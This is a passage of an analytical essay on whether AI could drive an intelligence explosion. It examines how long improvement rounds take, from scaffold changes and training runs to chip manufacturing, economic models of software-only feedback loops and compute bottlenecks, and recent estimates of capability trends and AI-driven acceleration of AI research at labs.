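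Self-improvement could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and training runs

The shortest rounds change only the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. Ord says such a round takes seconds, but finding out whether a change has helped takes longer. The earlier example of an agent task, which takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second, would take about a minute at 1,500. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 51% takes around 40,000 attempts with each version. Those attempts can run at the same time, so they require more chips but not much more time.

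Ord doubts that scaffold changes can sustain an explosion on their own. An AI might gain something each time it redesigns its scaffold, but the improvements should soon run out if the model stays the same.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on much less data than the original run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that this takes days to months. A small job can be quicker. At six seconds per step, the pace at which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a thousand steps take less than two hours. Reinforcement learning on very long tasks can take months, because the model has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them.

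A full training run for a leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate. Latency would allow a much shorter one. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2026, with 20 tokens per weight:

1. The run uses 58 trillion tokens.
2. With batches of 25 million tokens, that makes 2.3 million steps.
3. Each step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, as in Epoch AI's example of the latency wall.
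4. All the steps together therefore take at least 2.8 hours.

Finishing that fast would require almost 800 times as many chips as a three-month run, even with no loss of efficiency, and the actual loss would be large. So the length of a training run depends mainly on how many chips a lab has and how much computation it wants to use to train the model.

Better software can also shorten training. If a new method halves the computation needed, a lab can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) uses this tradeoff to estimate how much retraining would slow a software-driven explosion in AI progress. If the efficiency of AI software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, retraining raises that to six, because labs have to use one doubling to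 shorten training runs.

Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Runs of 100 days at first | Runs of 30 days at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
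| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

These results assume that the feedback from software is strong enough for progress to accelerate, which is a separate question. They reach infinity only because the simulation retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum time per round. The comparison still shows that long training runs could stretch an explosion from months to a year or two. Shortening the runs beforehand would remove much of that delay.

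Training takes up only part of a round. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that one to two years passed between a lab's leading models, several times as long as a training run. Much of the remaining time went to research and experiments, which AI could speed up.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

Improving AI through better chips takes longer, because someone has to manufacture them. Engineers design the chip and send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the wafers and cuts them into chips. Other machines package the chips with memory and test them, and workers then install them in servers and data centres.

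AI may already have shortened the time it takes to design a chip. OpenAI (2026) reports that its first chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom to run language models, and its own models sped up parts of the design and optimisation. Tom's Hardware puts the usual design time for such a chip at a year and a half to two years, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts it at two to three years.

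The comparison probably overstates what AI contributed. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time to tape-out at about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how long the work would have taken without its models.

In 2021, Google engineers reported that an AI could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that can take specialists months. Other engineers questioned whether the AI did better than existing software. Even a large time saving on this task would shorten only one part of the chip design process.

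Going by the dates Shan and colleagues give, Jalapeño taped out in about autumn 2025. OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory by June 2026 and planned to deploy the first chips by the end of the year. Getting from tape-out to deployment would therefore take about 14 months, longer than the design took.

| Stage | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18–24 |
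| Making the wafers | 3–5 months |
| Packaging and factory tests | 1–2 months |
| Laboratory tests, production in quantity and installation | 7–10 months |

The times for wafers, packaging and factory tests are typical for advanced chips, and the last row is the rest of Jalapeño's 14 months. A wafer takes months because it goes through around a thousand steps, one after another. Companies usually test samples before they make a chip in large numbers, so the design goes through the factory at least twice. If the samples have a serious fault, engineers must correct the design and start manufacturing again.

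By Amdahl's law, faster design can shorten a round only so far. Design takes 18 to 24 months and everything else takes 14, so a round takes 32 to 38 months. Cutting design to nine months would shorten the round to 23 months. Even if AI could design a perfect chip instantly, the round would still take 14 months, so faster design can speed up a round by at most 2.3 to 2.7 times.

Companies can release chips more often than this by working on several at once. HotHardware says the next version of Jalapeño is reportedly due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. Even with yearly releases, one round of the feedback loop can take longer than a year, because it runs from the idea for a chip to a working chip. A model that runs on the 2028 chip can't influence the 2029 chip if engineers have already sent that design to the factory.

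### New manufacturing processes

A new chip can use an existing manufacturing process, but making transistors smaller requires a new process. TSMC develops several processes at the same time, so its main ones arrive two to three years apart even though each takes longer than that to develop. To test a change from start to finish, engineers have to send wafers through the whole process. If they need ten such tests in a row and each takes three to five months, the tests alone take two and a half to four years. They can save time by testing only the affected steps, but some problems appear only in a complete chip.

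If a process needs a new factory, construction takes years, according to Forethought. Developing new printing technology takes even longer. The finest circuits on today's chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Researchers began work on EUV in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it for mass production around 2019. Ord estimates that designing a successor would take decades. AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but people or robots would still have to build and test light sources, mirrors and machines.

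### Which delays would remain?

The minimum times below are rough estimates for a case in which AI does all the planning, programming and design instantly, but testing, training and manufacturing take about as long as they do now.

| What changes | Time today | Rough minimum | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or tools | Minutes to days | Minutes | How fast the model generates text in tests |
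| Fine-tuning | Hours to months | Hours | Training steps and the model's attempts at tasks |
| Full training run | About 3 months | Weeks | Number of chips and size of the run |
| Chip on an existing process | 2–3 years | About 1 year | Factories, testing and installation |
| New process | Several years | 2–3 years | Experiments on wafers |
| New lithography | Decades | Many years | Building and testing new machines |

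Hardware latency matters most in rounds that change prompts or tools, and in some that use fine-tuning. These rounds are already short, and a tenfold cut in latency might reduce a test from half an hour to a few minutes. In the example of a full training run, latency accounts for less than three hours out of three months. Latency hardly affects the time a wafer spends in a factory.

Rounds of different lengths also run at the same time. A lab can change its scaffold every day, fine-tune every week and replace the whole model every few months. Forethought expects developers to use the shortest rounds first and turn to longer ones as the gains run out. How fast AI improves over several years therefore depends on which rounds still produce large gains as well as how short the shortest is.

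People cause delays too. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026, its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. OpenAI also reports that human steering and bottlenecks still matter.

Checking results can also take longer than producing them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. In AI research, a mistake like this could end up in the next model if nobody found it in time. More capable AI could take over much of the checking, but only if its developers trust it enough.

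Some delays might be deliberate. Ord's examples are limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and requirements for human control. He also suggests making leading labs report their generation times, especially for full training runs and reinforcement learning. Measurements of growth alone can't show whether an explosion will continue, because that depends partly on how much shorter the rounds can get.

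Forethought estimates that AI progress could become at most about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Effective training compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software, would then double about once a day instead of every three months. To sustain that pace with a month-long training run in each round, every new model would need about a billion times the effective compute of the last. If a round took one day, each model would need only twice as much, but today only small changes to a model or its scaffold can be made that quickly.

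## Can AI capability grow quickly on unchanged hardware?

A new chip takes years to design, manufacture and install, but a lab can load new software onto its existing chips in minutes. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore often think it would start with software. In the strongest form of this view, AI progress would accelerate even if nobody added any chips.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for this in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published. The argument runs roughly as follows:

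1. Better software lets the same chips do more.
2. AI can do the research that produces better software.
3. Better software therefore gives a lab more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already has.
4. Each improvement adds enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

There is good evidence that AI capability can grow quickly on unchanged hardware. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the leading models. Someone who kept the same GPU could therefore run a much better model on it every year.

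The second premise is already partly true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code for running models.

The fourth premise is the most uncertain, and it needs some mathematics.

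### When does the feedback loop speed up?

Economists who study innovation often use an equation like this one:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L the amount of research labour and θ a constant. The two exponents describe what makes research harder:

- λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
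- φ (phi) describes how the difficulty of research changes. If φ is 1, a constant research staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better, because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

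dA/dt = constant · A^(φ + λ)

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to r = λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The values below are only examples.

| λ | φ | φ + λ | r | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer than the last |
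| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | As long as the last |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% less time than the last |

If the first doubling in the bottom row took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. Ord expects each round to have a minimum length, which would prevent this.

Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That range allows for either an explosion, which requires r above 1, or a slowdown. Even if r starts above 1, it should fall as software approaches its limits, although Forethought thinks those are many orders of magnitude away.

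### Research also needs chips

The equation leaves out the experiments researchers need to run. They have to test their ideas by training models, and on unchanged hardware a million AI researchers would share the same chips for this.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the equation. They replace L with a research effort F that combines labour L with research computation K:

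F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much computation counts relative to labour. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how much research effort grows if computation stays fixed and γ is one half. It also gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth.

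| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | φ > 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the lack of experiments caps research effort. With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort. An explosion would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

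### Two estimates of σ that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies divided their spending between staff and computation up to 2024. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and cover only 27 company-years. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computation from GPU rental rates.

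Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies buy more than 1% extra computation per employee when that relative price falls by 1%, σ is above 1 and computation can replace labour fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu found that companies bought 2.58% more, so an explosion remains possible.

Their other version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw computation. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model, so experiments need more computation as models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

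The answers differ because a FLOP became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on both. They would spend a larger share on computation as it got cheaper if it could replace staff, and a larger share on experiments despite the higher price if they couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is secure. Companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computation companies used for training, a ratio they took from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant from year to year, so the second calculation can hardly show how companies vary that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong.

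The higher estimate also has problems. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version of the equation were right. Calculating the price of computation differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

### Getting more out of each experiment

One reply to the objection is that AI researchers could use smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed saving doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

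Growing AI capability quickly on unchanged hardware may be difficult because some methods behave differently at scale. For example, estimates of critical batch size may not hold for much larger runs.

AI could also choose its experiments better. Suppose 5% of the ideas a lab tests turn out to be useful. If better judgment raised this to 20%, the lab would get four times as many useful results from the same chips. This gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but a better researcher may also find bigger improvements or learn more from a failed test.

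Current models are weak at this kind of judgment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents also struggle to plan experiments, although they have cut the time for testing experimental tools from several days to one.

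Unchanged hardware would help in one respect, because the computation needed for a full-size test would stop growing. Near-frontier experiments needed more and more computation because labs' largest training runs grew every year, and those runs would stop growing if the number of chips did. Labs could still run only a fixed number of full-size tests, however.

### Many copies or one fast thinker?

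Better software can give a lab more copies of an AI researcher or make each copy faster. Adding copies is easier, but it helps only with work that can be divided, such as testing many settings, reviewing code and searching the literature. Debugging usually has to be done in sequence because each test determines what to try next. The same is true of proofs in which every step builds on the last and experiments in which each result suggests the next.

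By Amdahl's law, if 10% of a project must be done in sequence, a thousand copies of a model can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. A faster model also shortens the sequential steps, unless they consist of waiting for a training run.

On a fixed set of chips, a lab has to choose between the two. In the simulation of Llama 3.1 405B described earlier, 128 chips could run either about 380 copies or a single copy 17.7 times as fast. With crowding, 380 copies do the work of 380^λ researchers:

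- if λ is 0.6, they do the work of 35, twice as much as the fast copy;
- if λ is 0.4, they do the work of 11, and the fast copy is better.

The two options are equal when λ is about 0.48. A lab could also use both, running thousands of slow copies on work that divides easily and a few fast ones on the tasks that hold up the rest.

Copies of the same model probably also share its blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's ideas more than human researchers do. On the other hand, Whitfill and Wu's equation treats every unit of research labour as equally good. A more capable model could have an idea that no number of copies of a weaker model would find, so progress could be faster than the equation suggests.

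### When software outgrows the chips

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle:

R = χ · a / h

Here a is how strongly research productivity rises as AI improves, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements grow from cycle to cycle. If it is below 1, they fade, even though AI may still be speeding up research substantially.

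A lab can't make this amplification arbitrarily fast by adding research effort, because an extra improvement can grow at most R-fold per cycle. If a cycle takes six months, the improvement needs at least six months to double when R is 2, and at least 3.6 years when R is 1.1.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with that six-month cycle. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) mark levels of 0.5 and 0.8 on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1. Burtsev set the pace so that AI would reach "AGI" in 24 years if there were no feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts.

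| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R never rises above 1, but the feedback still brings ASI almost 22 years sooner. In every case, R eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder near the top of the scale. A new approach to AI could raise that ceiling and start another period of amplification. No one has measured most of the inputs, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

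The model then adds a limit on hardware. Physical headroom is the computation available when AGI software is ready, divided by the amount needed to run it. Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computation as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. With the feedback strength at 3, a headroom of 8 causes no delay, because the supply grows enough in the 11.8 years between AGI and ASI. With a headroom of 2, the supply takes 15.6 years to reach the required level, so ASI arrives almost four years late. With a headroom of 0.75, AGI is also delayed, by more than a year, because there are not enough chips to run it.

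If hardware didn't grow at all, even a headroom of 8 would be too small for ASI under these assumptions, and software would have to cut its computing needs by another factor of 12.5. But the assumed growth is very slow by current standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than five years.

Burtsev's hardware limit delays the use of a new AI, but the software keeps improving as if that AI were already doing research. In a real shortage, a lab without enough chips to run its best model couldn't use that model to develop the next one, so the delays would probably be longer than these.

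### How fast are capability and cost changing?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, growing tenfold per year. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months (METR, 2026).

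The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace this shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

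Higher spending per task doesn't seem to explain the trend either. When Redwood Research counted only models below a given cost ratio, the doubling time stayed near three months, even with strict limits. However, AI may succeed mostly at the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look more affordable than it is.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about as fast as time horizons have grown. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this cost falls about 13-fold per year. Earlier estimates vary widely with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites costs falling 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

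| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 10-fold |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold fall |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3-fold |
| FLOPs per dollar, from the V100 to the H100 | 1.2-fold |

Cheaper chips account for a factor of only 1.2 in the 13-fold fall in cost. The remaining factor of about 11 probably comes mostly from better training methods, smaller models and more efficient ways of running them. This strongly supports the premise that better software lets the same chips do more.

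The fall in model prices doesn't show that software would have improved as fast without more chips. Labs often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, so the low price of one model can depend on an expensive training run for another. Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. The labs that found better methods also had more computation for experiments every year.

Time horizons are even harder to compare with computation, because they have no natural scale. A task that is ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard, so dividing 10 by 2.6 doesn't measure software progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had come mostly without larger training runs. But those gains came from reasoning models, which use more computation to answer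 each question.

Most of these measurements also use tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where easily checked answers suit reinforcement learning. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower, citing evidence that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far less from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

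OpenAI's other figures are a little more favourable. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of those that take four to eight hours. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, though at METR's pace it would have almost quadrupled. Kinniment and colleagues also report much longer horizons, of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours.

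### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts in November 2026, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

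METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. Scores on a benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also saw no sign that a lack of computation for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

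Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this figure properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself raised further doubts, because the index covers easily checked tasks and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

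Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to give them more computation as well. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls to less than half once this extra computation is counted. METR's finding about training computation doesn't contradict this, because computation for experiments is a separate quantity.

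In the formula, doubling both labour and research computation doubles the pace of progress. If hardware is unchanged and computation stays fixed, labour would have to grow 3.5-fold to double the pace. A tenfold increase in labour would make progress only 3.5 times as fast.

OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests a smaller benefit from AI. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. By Greenblatt's formula, those losses would slow progress by about 15% and 24% respectively, so the agents would be speeding up research by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. These stated trade-offs are a rough guide, and the researchers may not have considered how losing agents would affect other teams. METR gave little weight to similar polls at Anthropic, where some staff estimated their own speed-up to be as high as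 12-fold.

Even a reliable estimate that the pace had doubled wouldn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Progress may speed up once, when labs' researchers start using agents, and then continue at a steady, higher pace. By contrast, if φ + λ were 1.2, the pace would double again after every five doublings of software efficiency, without any new chips. Nobody has seen whether the pace keeps rising on fixed hardware, because every leading lab has kept adding chips while its software improved.
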